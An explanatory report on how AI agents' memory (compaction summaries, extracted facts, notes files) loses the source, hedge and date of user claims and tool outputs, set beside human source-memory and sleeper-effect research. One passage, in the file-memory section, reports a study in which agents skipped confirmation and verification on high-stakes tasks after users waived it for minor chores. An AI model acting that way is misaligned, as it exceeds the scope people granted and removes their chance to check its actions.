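# Source amnesia in AI agents: how user claims and tool outputs become unattributed memories

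## How an agent's history becomes its memory

Source amnesia means keeping information after losing track of where, when or from whom it came. The term comes from the study of human memory, but the same thing often happens in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than its model can take in at once, so the software around the model replaces older text with shorter text. This often removes phrases such as "the user said" or "the search returned". At a later step, the model then treats a guess or an outdated search result as fact.

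### What the model reads

On its own, a language model only produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, which can be a web search, a code interpreter or any other program. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the usual loop. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the tool runs, and its response is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Tool output is anything the tool returns, such as a web page, a file or a list of test results.

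The model has no other record of the conversation. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains to users of its Claude models that every turn sends the whole conversation through the model again. The conversation has to fit in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

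A person chatting will rarely type that much, but an agent fills the space quickly, mostly with tool output. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes a research agent, built on a Claude model, that compared eight long review documents about animals and yeast used in ageing research. By the end of the run, the context held 335,279 tokens, of which file contents made up 96.3 percent and the user's request 0.1 percent. The task was heavy on documents, so other agents will have a different mix, but the run shows how little of an agent's history may come from its user.

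The model does not receive all this as one undivided text. Each message carries a role, a label that in the *Model Spec* "specifies the source of each message". The system role marks messages from OpenAI, and the developer role marks those from whoever built the application. User, assistant and tool mark the end user's input, the model's own output and the output of programs. The application sets the role and the model cannot, so a slip in the model's writing will not turn a user's remark into a test result. (OpenAI has revised the document since, but message roles do not appear among the August 2026 changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).)

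These labels are less precise than they look. OpenAI also uses the user role as a catch-all for data it wants to give the model, and developers can submit assistant messages that no model wrote. In He's code, user messages also contain tool results, which only a block type distinguishes from the user's words. A label also shows only the last channel a claim came through, so an official manual and an anonymous rumour found by web search are both labelled as tool output. OpenAI designed the roles to settle whose instructions prevail in a conflict, not whose factual claims deserve belief. Still, as long as the original messages remain in the context window, the model can see that one sentence came from the user and another from a search.

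In an invented example, a deployment agent is moving a web service to version 4 of some software. A user tells it, "I think staging was backed up last night" (staging is a copy of the service where engineers test changes before applying them to the live one). The agent searches the web and finds an old forum post in which someone says version 4 reads the old configuration files. It runs a test suite, which passes. Some hours later, the context window is nearly full, and a three-sentence summary replaces the history.

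| What entered the history | Label in the history | What the summary reads |
|---|---|---|
| The user's remark, "I think staging was backed up last night" | User | "Staging is backed up." |
| An old forum post about version 4 and the old configuration files | Tool | "Version 4 reads the old configuration." |
| The output of a test suite that passed | Tool | "Tests pass." |

### Three places a claim can go

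Agents can keep information beyond the context window in several ways. The example uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a threshold version that starts by default at 150,000 tokens. The model writes a summary, and on later requests Anthropic's servers drop every message before it. The default prompt includes a warning that the raw history may be unavailable later and an instruction to write down anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention sources, so the model can attribute a claim, as in "the user thinks staging has a backup", but isn't required to. Developers can replace the default prompt with their own.

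He shows the mechanism in about 25 lines of code. The program writes the conversation as a transcript, tagging each line as user, assistant or tool result. It asks a model to summarise the transcript and returns the summary as a single new message with the user role. The summarising model receives the tags, but the program has no step to preserve them in the summary. In He's demonstration, a user asks about six organisms in turn and the assistant supplies lifespans and other figures. The summary collects those figures in a table headed "Key Facts Learned", so the assistant's own statements are now listed as facts in a message labelled as the user's. Anthropic's production version puts the summary in a compaction block, which identifies the text as a summary but does not record who contributed which sentence.

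When He ran the full research agent with compaction on, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all the earlier turns, including eight documents. He then searched the summary for six details. It contained three facts central to the task but lacked three figures from the documents' appendices. The check counted a detail as preserved whether or not the summary tied it to a document.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer compaction option that keeps the most recent turns word for word, including their labels, and summarises only what came before them. In the invented example, that might keep the test result intact, since it is recent, but still reduce the remark about the backup, which came first, to a summary. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction whose result is encrypted and not meant for people to interpret, though some of the original messages may survive beside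 it. An outsider cannot read the encrypted part to check whether an attribution is still there.

In fact extraction, a language model turns a conversation into short standalone statements, which the software saves in a searchable store. When a question comes up later, the software finds the statements closest to it in meaning or wording and pastes a few into the context window. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) includes its extraction prompt, which is modelled on the memory product Mem0. The prompt calls for each fact to be "concise" and "self-contained", so that it makes sense without the original conversation. Each fact also gets a type, such as event or opinion, and a field named "speakers".

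The prompt defines that field as the speakers the fact is about, though it looks like a label for the fact's source. Its example is a sentence about Alice adopting a dog, filed under Alice. The entry would be the same if someone else had passed on the news. A claim about a staging server is not about any speaker, so the record would have no natural place for the user who made it.

Other stores keep a link to the source message. The extraction prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) also produces self-contained sentences in the third person, such as "John wants to keep reaching for new goals", but it requires each one to carry the identifier of the message it came from. Software can use that identifier to find the original wording if the message is still stored. The identifier doesn't help a model that sees only the sentence.

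Developers can also skip the rewriting and store the raw conversation. Yuan and colleagues compared extracted facts and session summaries with raw conversation cut into pieces of three turns, each with speaker names and timestamps. On 1,540 questions about long conversations, using the most common search method, the model answered 77.9 percent correctly with the raw pieces, 72.2 percent with extracted facts and 70.1 percent with summaries. The comparison used one fairly small model and one benchmark, and the advantage may shrink when space is tight. But it suggests that developers don't have to discard the speaker's name to get accurate recall.

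Finally, an agent can write notes to files and read them back later. When a developer turns on the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Anthropic adds an instruction telling the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works. The model chooses how to word these notes. The deployment agent might write "staging backed up" in a progress file, and a new session the next morning would open that file. Because a program fetched the note, it would arrive as tool output, labeled as coming from the memory file, with nothing to show that the claim came from the user.

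Some products skip even the fetching step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads up to 200 lines of what Anthropic calls "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions" into the context. Notes of this kind can strongly affect an agent's behavior. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memory from earlier, harmless sessions. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks. The agents lost track of the request's scope rather than its source, but in both cases a remark continues to have influence outside the circumstances that limited it.

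File-based memory can also come with records of origin. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises an audit log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from. Such a log would identify the session that wrote the backup note, but a developer would have to read that session's transcript to learn that the claim came from a user who said "I think".

So none of the three forms has to preserve the labels of the original history, and any trace of origin that survives does so because a designer included it. How and how often the rewriting strips attributions from individual sentences is a separate question.

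### What counts as source amnesia

The invented summary is a case of source amnesia because it kept the claims but lost their sources. In the original history, the role label and the surrounding messages showed that the remark about the backup came from a user. The summary could have preserved this with an attribution, which is the part of a sentence or record that names the source of a claim, as in "the user said staging was backed up". The summary also lost the hedge "I think", which marked the claim as uncertain, and the words "last night", which gave it a date. These losses can occur separately. "The user said staging is backed up" keeps the attribution and drops the hedge, while "staging is probably backed up" keeps the hedge and drops the attribution.

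The summary may still be accurate. Staging may well have a backup, and the forum post may be right about version 4. But three claims with very different support now have the same form. The first rests on one person's uncertain recollection and the last on the agent's own test run, and an agent that later reads only the summary cannot tell the difference. This difficulty motivates tracing tools such as *LMLineage* (2026), which lists persistent memory as an input alongside user turns, retrieved documents and tool results, and calls the provenance of what agents then produce "opaque". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) points out that in a long-running agent, the source of an early conclusion is gone by the time a later step relies on it, so that step cannot rederive the conclusion.

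Sentences like these become first-person memory, which is stored text that the agent reads as its own knowledge or experience rather than someone else's report. Such text is only sometimes written in the first person. He's research agent started with a developer's instruction that began "You are a biology research analyst", and the summary after compaction opened with "I am a biology research analyst". That change is harmless and probably useful. But Anthropic's default prompt introduces the history with "You have written a partial transcript", which encourages the model to read everything else in it the same way, including text that came from web pages, files and users.

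Fabrication differs from source amnesia because there is no source to lose. Suppose the deployment agent's summary had read "The database team confirmed the backup", when no such team appeared in the history. Nobody ever made that claim. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) and *REMORA* (2026) both address memories that yield wrong answers, and *REMORA*, a voice assistant for personal recall, treats a fluent invention as "a corrupted memory". It stores a pointer to the origin of every record, which helps with both faults. A search for the origin of an invented claim finds nothing, while the backup claim leads back to a real remark that was weaker than the summary suggests. Some cases are mixed, such as "The backup log shows that staging is backed up", which attributes a claim that someone did make to a source that the model made up.

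Standard tests can miss the difference. Yuan and colleagues sorted wrong answers into failures to retrieve the right memory, failures to use it, and hallucinations, which they defined as answers that contradict the retrieved memories. If the deployment agent reports that staging has a backup, it contradicts nothing in its memory, so the report would not count as a hallucination. If the backup happens to exist, the answer is correct and the score does not reflect the missing source.

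Forgetting is the loss of the claim itself. If the summary had left out the backup, a later step would find nothing about it and could ask the user or inspect the server. Some ways of saving space cause forgetting by design. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes an option in Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, that trims the message history to a set percentage, so claims and their labels disappear together. Anthropic's tool-result clearing, which He describes alongside compaction, comes close to the reverse of source amnesia because it deletes the content of old tool results but keeps the record of each call. The deployment agent would lose the forum post but keep its search query, and could run the search again.

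An empty memory is often safer than a lossy one. *Reclaim Evaluation* compared the two across eight models, and the lossy memory was never better. It was worse for four of the models, which confidently gave a wrong value once the source was gone, when they would have abstained with an empty memory.

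## How people keep a fact and lose its source

People also remember facts after forgetting where they learned them. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder linked to alcoholism. A few minutes later she could sometimes give details of the story, but she denied that anyone had read her one and thought the details had come to her by chance.

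*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) collects several cases of people who remembered a fact but forgot its source. In one, a young man with a head injury learned the answers to obscure trivia questions, such as who held the world record for shaking hands (Theodore Roosevelt). Twenty minutes later he knew more than half of the answers, but he remembered how he had learned them only 11 percent of the time. He usually thought he had guessed or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine.

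In cases like these, each patient had learned from a single person, so the only possible mistake was to forget that person altogether. Studies of healthy people allowed only the opposite mistake, confusing one source with another. In one study, students saw faces in two rooms and later had to say which room each face had appeared in, with no option to answer "neither". Schacter and colleagues wanted a test that allowed both mistakes. They used "source forgetting" for cases where someone recalls a fact and knows it came from the experiment but names the wrong experimenter. They used "source amnesia" for cases where someone recalls the fact but attributes it to a guess or to something outside the experiment, such as television. For AI agents, "source amnesia" covers both errors, but the narrower distinction is useful for comparing agents with people.

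### An experiment with invented facts

The two experiments used made-up facts about people, such as "Bob Hope's father was a fireman". Some of the names were famous and others, such as Alice Reznak, were invented. Because the facts were made up, participants could only have learned them in the laboratory. The researchers mixed in general-knowledge questions, such as what sport Babe Ruth played, so that "I read it somewhere" would seem a reasonable answer.

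Eight patients with severe memory disorders took part in the first experiment. The causes included Alzheimer's disease, head injury, encephalitis and a burst aneurysm. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table, and one asked a question and supplied the answer. The experimenters repeated the question after either one or four others, at most a few minutes later. If the patient answered correctly, they asked how the patient knew the answer.

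This was far too easy for people with healthy memories, so the second experiment was harder. Two experimenters read 54 invented facts and 18 true ones to 24 students at the University of Toronto. Half of the students took the test after 20 minutes and the other half after a week. The longer delay was meant to weaken the students' memory to the patients' level, and it did. Students recalled 31 percent of the invented facts after a week, compared with 30 percent for the patients overall.

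| Group and delay | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Guess or outside source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, one question later | 36% | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Patients, four questions later | 24% | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| Students, 20 minutes later | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, one week later | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The last three columns divide the facts that people recalled by the source they gave. Across both delays, patients attributed 39 percent of their correct answers to something other than the experimenters. One remembered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had learned it from a newspaper article. More often, patients said they had guessed or worked out the answer. After a week, the students, who remembered about as many facts, made this mistake only 6 percent of the time. They did confuse the two experimenters, and that error tripled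 over the week. Their outside attributions also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

So a weak memory alone did not produce the patients' pattern, at least within a week. Schacter and colleagues suspected a further problem involving the frontal lobes. Patients who did worse on two tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage also made more outside attributions, with a correlation of 0.74. But four other patients, who had signs of frontal damage without a severe memory disorder, made no such errors, even though they recalled only 17 percent of the facts after half an hour. The errors seemed to require both frontal damage and a severe memory disorder. This evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on eight patients and a correlation that the researchers looked for after the fact.

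The comparison between the groups is also imperfect because the patients and students did different tasks. A week is also short, since healthy people eventually forget the whole episode of learning a fact. As Schacter and colleagues point out, hardly anyone remembers who first told them that George Washington was the first US president. Strikingly, the patients forgot the episode within minutes while still remembering the fact.

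### Memories without labels

People can remember "fireman" without remembering who said it. The most influential explanation is that they mostly don't store sources as such. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out this account, the source-monitoring framework, in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Under the framework, a memory has no label giving its origin, so people infer the source from what the memory is like when the question comes up.

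Details such as place, time, colour, tone of voice, emotion, or traces of their own thinking can help people work out where a memory came from. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, which suggests it came from radio rather than television. People can use the same reasoning to tell real events from imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined ones tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining them. These are only average differences, so the inference can go wrong.

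Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, break remembering a source into steps. The brain has to register details and bind them to the event. Later it has to retrieve them, weigh them and compare them with expectations, such as Chris having a deeper voice than Alex. A failure at any step can produce an error. The error may be merely embarrassing, like praising a restaurant to the friend who recommended it, or dangerous, like remembering that you took your heart medicine when you only thought about taking it.

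Binding can also go wrong by attaching details from one real event to the memory of a similar one. The false memory is then more convincing because it feels rich and specific. Mitchell and MacPherson describe brain-imaging work in which a region that deals with context was more active during these errors than during true memories.

The framework can explain the students' errors. Both experimenters in the second study were women, sitting at the same table and reading the same sort of sentence, so students had many clues that a fact came from that session but few about which woman had read it. Schacter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that shows this more directly. People watched three speakers make statements, either all on one television monitor or each on a separate one. The number of monitors did not affect how many statements people remembered, but those who saw three monitors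 were much better at remembering who had said what.

A source can also affect a belief without leaving a record. People tend to give more weight to sources they consider reliable, but *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* argues that they seem to leave most beliefs without source tags and often assign a source afterwards. Even in a simple case, the source of a belief can be hard to classify. Someone who expects rain after a weather report could have got that belief from the map, the presenter or a combination of the two.

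A person has to reconstruct a source that was never written down, but an agent's original messages carry role labels that record the source, and the agent later loses those labels.

### Messages that gain force

Losing a source does the most harm when the source was the reason for doubt. Psychologists use the term "discounting cue" for any information that gives people grounds to distrust a message, such as an unreliable author or a note saying that the conclusion is false. People who remember the message but forget the cue may come to believe something they first dismissed. In the sleeper effect, a message that people first discounted becomes more persuasive over time.

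The idea goes back to research on American soldiers in the Second World War. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes how Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film. The film appeared to have had more effect after nine weeks. The researchers suggested that soldiers had discounted the film at first because they suspected the motives behind it, and had later remembered its message but not its source. They could not check this because everyone had seen a film from the same source.

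In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four current topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and varied the source credited for each article. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy. Others saw the same article credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1 percent trusted. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

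Students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, but trusted sources changed their opinions much more. On a four-question quiz, they averaged 3.4 correct answers for articles from trusted sources and 3.3 for the others. The net shift in opinion, which is the percentage of cases where a student moved towards an article's position minus the percentage where a student moved away, was 23.0 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. Over the next four weeks, the net shift fell by 10.7 points for trusted sources and rose by 7.4 for distrusted ones, leaving them at about 12 and 14 percent and eliminating the trusted sources' advantage.

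Forgetting the source did not explain the result well. Among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source's position, 93 percent could name the source straight after reading and 55 percent still could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people didn't have to forget the source, only stop thinking of it spontaneously when the topic came up. This became known as the dissociation hypothesis. It implies that a reminder of the source should bring the doubt back. In a later experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded people who the speaker had been just before the final measurement, and the difference between trusted and distrusted sources returned.

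### A rise or only a narrowing gap

Two different patterns can look like a sleeper effect. Suppose people rate their agreement with a claim on a 15-point scale. Those who hear it from a trusted source start at 10 and fall to 7, while those who hear it from a distrusted source start at 6 and stay there. The gap has shrunk from four points to one, but no one has become more convinced. Researchers call this a relative sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, agreement in the distrusted-source group would rise, say from 6 to 8, and people who never heard the claim would not show the same rise.

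The group that receives no message helps rule out two other explanations for an increase in agreement. Opinions drift over time, so the increase may have nothing to do with the message. A distrusted source can also backfire and lower people's agreement below where it would have been otherwise, and if they later drift back to normal, the recovery can be mistaken for growing persuasion.

The Yale experiment did not establish that the rise for distrusted sources was more than chance. Its impressive statistical result concerned the difference between trusted and distrusted sources, and it had no comparison group that read nothing. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, found that no experiment since the original wartime study had reported a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source. The wartime study had reported one, but only for some of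 its opinion questions, and it gave no rule in advance for choosing them. About three-quarters of the recent textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves nevertheless presented the effect as established.

The researchers had wanted to use the sleeper effect, in which agreement with a distrusted message rises over time, to study how people resist persuasion. They failed to produce it in seven attempts with 656 people in total. Participants heard a message on a health topic, such as an argument against routine medical check-ups. In the first two attempts, the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In later attempts, the researchers told people that the message wasn't necessarily based on fact. Ten to fourteen days afterwards, agreement with the distrusted messages was essentially where it had started. The combined experiments had a 95 percent chance of detecting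 a real rise of half a point on a 15-point scale.

The first three attempts also included trusted sources, and the usual narrowing appeared because agreement with trusted sources fell significantly while agreement with distrusted sources barely moved. The narrowing disappeared among people who had heard counterarguments before the message. Gillig and Greenwald accepted that people separate a message from its source over time and that a reminder can restore the source's influence, but both can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded. They wrote that they did not know where the absolute effect could be found, if it existed.

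### Why doubt might fade first

The failures led other researchers to ask what conditions an experiment would need to have a chance of producing the effect. In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues listed four. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the discounting cue must cancel that persuasion completely. People must then stop associating the cue with the message, and this must happen while the message still has some persuasive force. Gruder's team found absolute sleeper effects when their experiments met these conditions and none when they did not.

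*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 further experiments by a group that included Anthony Greenwald, who had also worked on the failed attempts. In most of them, students read many short messages on a computer and gave their opinions later in the same session. The last experiment repeated Gruder's study with a six-week delay. The researchers concluded that, to produce the effect, people should note the important arguments, see the reason for distrust after the message, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is.

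Their explanation, which they call differential decay, depends on the warning coming after the message. They treat the two as separate communications with opposite effects that roughly cancel at first. If the warning then loses its influence faster than the message, the message's influence begins to show. The explanation relies on earlier findings that what people hear first tends to influence them for longer, so a warning that comes second should fade sooner.

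A small formula makes the idea easier to follow. Let the message begin with a force of *M* and keep a fraction *m* of it each week, while the warning begins with a force of *C* and keeps a fraction *c*. The net persuasion after *t* weeks is then

*P*(*t*) = *M* × *m*^*t* − *C* × *c*^*t*

Suppose a message and the warning about it both begin with a force of 10, and each week the message keeps 90 percent of its force while the warning keeps 60 percent. Net persuasion, the message's force minus the warning's, is zero at first, 3.0 after one week and 5.3 after four. By week six it has fallen to 4.8, because the message is still fading and the warning has little force left to lose. If both kept 90 percent, the net would stay at zero. These numbers are invented, but they show that persuasion grows only if people forget the warning faster than the message. A researcher who measures at the wrong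 time could miss the peak.

Pratkanis and colleagues describe the sleeper effect as reliable under their conditions, which slightly overstates their results. They ran 29 separate tests. The effect was statistically significant in four of the 15 tests where the warning came after the message, and in one of the 14 where it came before. Many of these experiments were small, and the early ones did not follow the full procedure. The repeat of Gruder's study gives better support. With the original message, opinions rose by 0.30 standard deviations over six weeks when the warning came at the end, and fell slightly when it came at the beginning.

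### What the combined evidence shows

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the experiments available by March 2003, which gave them 72 data sets from 24 reports. They expressed each change in opinion as a *d* value, the change divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What people received | Average change over time (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
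| A message with a reason for trust | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| A message with no such information | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| A message with a reason for distrust | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

On average, discounted messages became slightly more persuasive, but people who had received no message changed by the same amount. The overall result is a relative sleeper effect, so Gillig and Greenwald were right about the typical experiment.

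Results varied a good deal around this average, though, and some of the variation followed the predicted pattern. Opinions rose when the reason for distrust came after the arguments and people had the ability and motivation to think about them. With this order, the average rise was 0.24 when people received the message more than once, 0.26 when the topic affected them personally and 0.25 when they already knew a lot about it. These increases were significantly larger than the drift among people who received no message, so they count as absolute sleeper effects. A change of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. When the reason for distrust came first, the corresponding averages were between −0.06 and 0.02.

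This result is somewhat uncomfortable because the people at risk are the ones who paid attention. They took in the arguments properly and accepted a reason to reject them, but some weeks later they remembered only the arguments. Someone who knows from the start that a source is unreliable may never engage with its arguments.

The type of warning also mattered. Messages followed by a disclaimer, a note saying that the message was wrong, gained 0.22 on average, while messages from distrusted sources gained only 0.02. Part of the difference comes from timing, because every disclaimer came at the end while most of the distrusted sources were named at the start. But messages whose distrusted source was named at the end still gained only 0.09 on average. These results bear on the common practice of adding a correction below a false text without changing the text, because such a correction works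 much like a disclaimer.

Gruder's second experiment compared five such warnings. The figures below come from Kumkale and Albarracín's reanalysis. The first column of numbers shows how much the message persuaded people despite the warning, compared with people who saw no message. The second shows how much their agreement rose later.

| Warning after the message | Persuasion at first (*d*) | Later rise (*d*) |
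|---|---|---|
| Note that the conclusion is false | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Statement meant to provoke resistance | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Note that repeats the conclusion and calls it wrong | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Provoking statement plus note that repeats the conclusion | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Provoking statement plus note that does not repeat it | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Broadly, the better a warning worked at first, the more its effect faded later. By the end, only 0.5 to 6 percent of people remembered these warnings, depending on the version. The link between a warning's initial strength and its later fading also held across the 26 data sets with suitable measurements. Gruder's conditions predict this link, since a message's influence can't recover from a warning that never suppressed it. Some of the link may be an artefact, because the first opinion score is used to calculate both the warning's strength and the later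 rise in opinion. A group that happened to score low at first would therefore seem to have a strong warning and a large rise.

Some direct evidence on memory comes from the 11 data sets that recorded how many people remembered the reason for distrust. The sleeper effect was larger in those where fewer people remembered it. The length of the delay had no clear influence, which is surprising for an effect that is supposed to depend on memory fading. People also forgot a lot of the message, and their memory of its content dropped by around 0.6 standard deviations or more between the two tests.

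The evidence for these findings is limited. The median study had 27 people in the group that received a reason for distrust, and 88 percent of the samples were university students. Repeated messages also tended to be about personally relevant topics that people knew well, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effects of repetition, relevance and prior knowledge. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign that unpublished failures had distorted the average. Overall, the evidence suggests that an absolute sleeper effect exists but is fairly small and needs particular conditions, while the narrowing gap between good and bad sources is common.

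### Guessing a source that is gone

People who can't recall where a claim came from often choose whichever source seems most likely given what the claim says. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a person who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. People can make such guesses without remembering the original event, but the guesses work well only when sources behave as expected.

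Correct guesses make it hard to tell how often people remember a source. In the experiment with invented facts, students who knew after a week that a fact came from one of the two experimenters picked the right one about 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. If they remembered the experimenter for a share *s* of these answers and guessed at random for the rest, the proportion correct would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this to 0.64 gives an *s* of 0.28, so perhaps little more than a quarter of the answers reflected memory of the right experimenter. Psychologists use more elaborate models of this kind to separate memory for a source from guessing.

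Guessing where a claim came from can protect people from a bad source they have forgotten. An encyclopedia entry on *Source Monitoring* mentions the problem of remembering whether a report of a space alien invasion came from a tabloid or a news magazine. Most readers would guess the tabloid and dismiss the story, even if they didn't remember reading it there. They wouldn't dismiss a false claim that sounds ordinary in this way, because its content gives them no reason to doubt it.

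People may lean towards trusting an ordinary claim when they don't know its source. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, messages with no source information were at first about as persuasive as messages from trusted sources. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that participants took an unnamed source to be credible. The setting may partly explain this, since a university researcher had handed participants the text. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically count a missing source against a claim.

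### How compaction differs from forgetting

The deployment agent's summary, which turned "I think staging was backed up last night" into "Staging is backed up", broadly resembles the sleeper effect. In both cases, a claim arrives with a reason for caution, the claim is separated from that reason, and a later decision may rely on the claim alone. However, the processes that separate them have little in common.

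People lose the link between a fact and its source gradually and incompletely. More than half of the Yale students who had disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it a month later, and a reminder of the source could revive its influence. In an AI agent, compaction can delete the reason for doubt in a single step, and later questions cannot recover it unless the summary or some other retained text preserves a trace. In the human experiments, a warning was most likely to lose its effect when it came after the message. A summarising model reads the whole history at once, and it can drop a hedge such as "I think" even from the sentence the hedge qualifies.

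People forget a message's arguments along with the warning about it, which limits how far their belief can rise. In the invented numbers above, net persuasion peaked at 5.3, although the message started with a force of 10. If a summary removed the warning at once and left the message untouched, net persuasion would jump to 10. A summary can even strengthen the claim, as it did with the backup. This gives a reason to expect that compaction could have a larger effect than human forgetting, though it doesn't show that it does.

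The distinction between source forgetting and source amnesia helps describe what the agent still has of a claim's origin. If software marks the text as a summary of earlier work, the model can trace the backup claim to the session, but not to a user, a web page or a test. This resembles the students, who knew they had learned a fact in the laboratory but not from whom. If the same sentence turns up in a notes file with no such marking, the agent is more like the patients, who had the answer but no episode to connect it to. The similarity is only in the pattern of errors, since brain injury and summarising code share no mechanism.

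When the patients credited a fact to an experimenter, they tended to choose whoever was asking the question at that moment. They were right 74 percent of the time if the same experimenter had asked it before and 42 percent if the other had. An agent could make a similar mistake by crediting a claim to whichever channel delivered it last, for example by treating a summary in a user message as the user's own words. Experiments on language models are needed to show how well they judge sources, but they have less information to use than people, who may remember a voice or a room. A model reading a bare sentence in a summary has only the sentence's wording, its plausibility and the surrounding text.

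Agents have one clear advantage over people in that the original log may still exist. A person who has lost the source of a belief can only search an altered memory or hope that someone else remembers. If an agent's software has kept the full history and the agent can access it, the agent can look up the user's exact words, including "I think". But something has to prompt the search, and that may be the hardest requirement to meet, because a flat statement contains no sign that there was anything to check.

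None of the sleeper-effect experiments described above involved an AI agent, so they cannot show whether agents have a sleeper effect. Experiments that follow a hedged remark into an agent's decision come closer, but a direct test would also need the comparisons that took psychologists decades to get right. Researchers would measure how readily an agent acts on a doubtful claim before and after compaction. They would do the same for an agent that received the claim from a reliable source and for one that never received it. If the first agent became readier to act on the claim and the agent without the claim did not change, that would be an absolute effect. If the only change was that the second agent became less willing to act on the claim from the reliable source, the gap would narrow even though the doubtful claim had no more influence than before. Restoring the user's original words just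 before the decision would then show whether a reminder works on an agent as it did on people.

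## How summaries and fact extraction remove attributions

The deployment agent's summary made several changes at once when it turned "I think staging was backed up last night" into "Staging is backed up." A model that rewrites a conversation can drop the speaker, the hedge, or the date, turn a report into an assertion, or merge the claim with claims from elsewhere. Some of these changes follow almost directly from instructions to write short, self-contained facts.

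### Five changes to one remark

If the user made the remark on a Tuesday, a careful summary might read, "On Tuesday the user said they thought staging had been backed up the night before." The table shows what a model might write if it made only one change to that sentence.

| Change | Possible memory | What a later step can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker dropped | "Someone thought on Tuesday that staging had been backed up the night before." | Whether an engineer or a stranger online made the claim |
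| Hedge dropped | "On Tuesday the user said staging had been backed up the night before." | That the user was unsure |
| Report turned into assertion | "Staging was probably backed up on Monday night." | That the claim came from someone else |
| Date dropped | "The user said they thought staging had been backed up." | Which changes the backup would include |
| Sources merged | "The user and a web search indicated that staging is backed up and ready for version 4." | Which part came from the user |

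A summary can drop the speaker without turning a report into an assertion. "Staging has reportedly been backed up" names no speaker, but the hearsay marker "reportedly" shows that someone passed the claim on. "Staging was probably backed up on Monday night" has no such marker, so it reads as an assertion, and "probably" sounds like the agent's own estimate even though the doubt was the user's.

The date matters because a backup from Monday night doesn't contain changes that engineers made on Wednesday. "Staging is backed up" can go from true to misleading in two days without anyone editing it. A search result needs its query for a similar reason. The deployment agent searched for information about old configuration files. If its summary reads "No known problems with version 4", later steps have no record that the search was about configuration files and could easily have missed a database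 bug.

Merging sources makes a mistake harder to undo. The statement "Staging is ready for the upgrade" might combine the user's remark, the forum post and the test run. If the forum post turns out to be wrong, a later step can't remove its contribution and keep the rest.

Removing duplicates can also merge sources. Suppose the user's remark and a later check of the backup log both produce the memory "Staging is backed up." Mem0's *Open Source*, a guide for developers who run Mem0 on their own servers, describes a step that removes exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. If the hash depends only on the wording, one record will remain for two different sources. The fact-extraction system that Yuan and colleagues tested lets a model decide whether to add a new fact, use it to update an old one, or discard it as redundant. With the user's guess already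 in memory, the log check would look redundant, even though it is the first good evidence that the backup exists.

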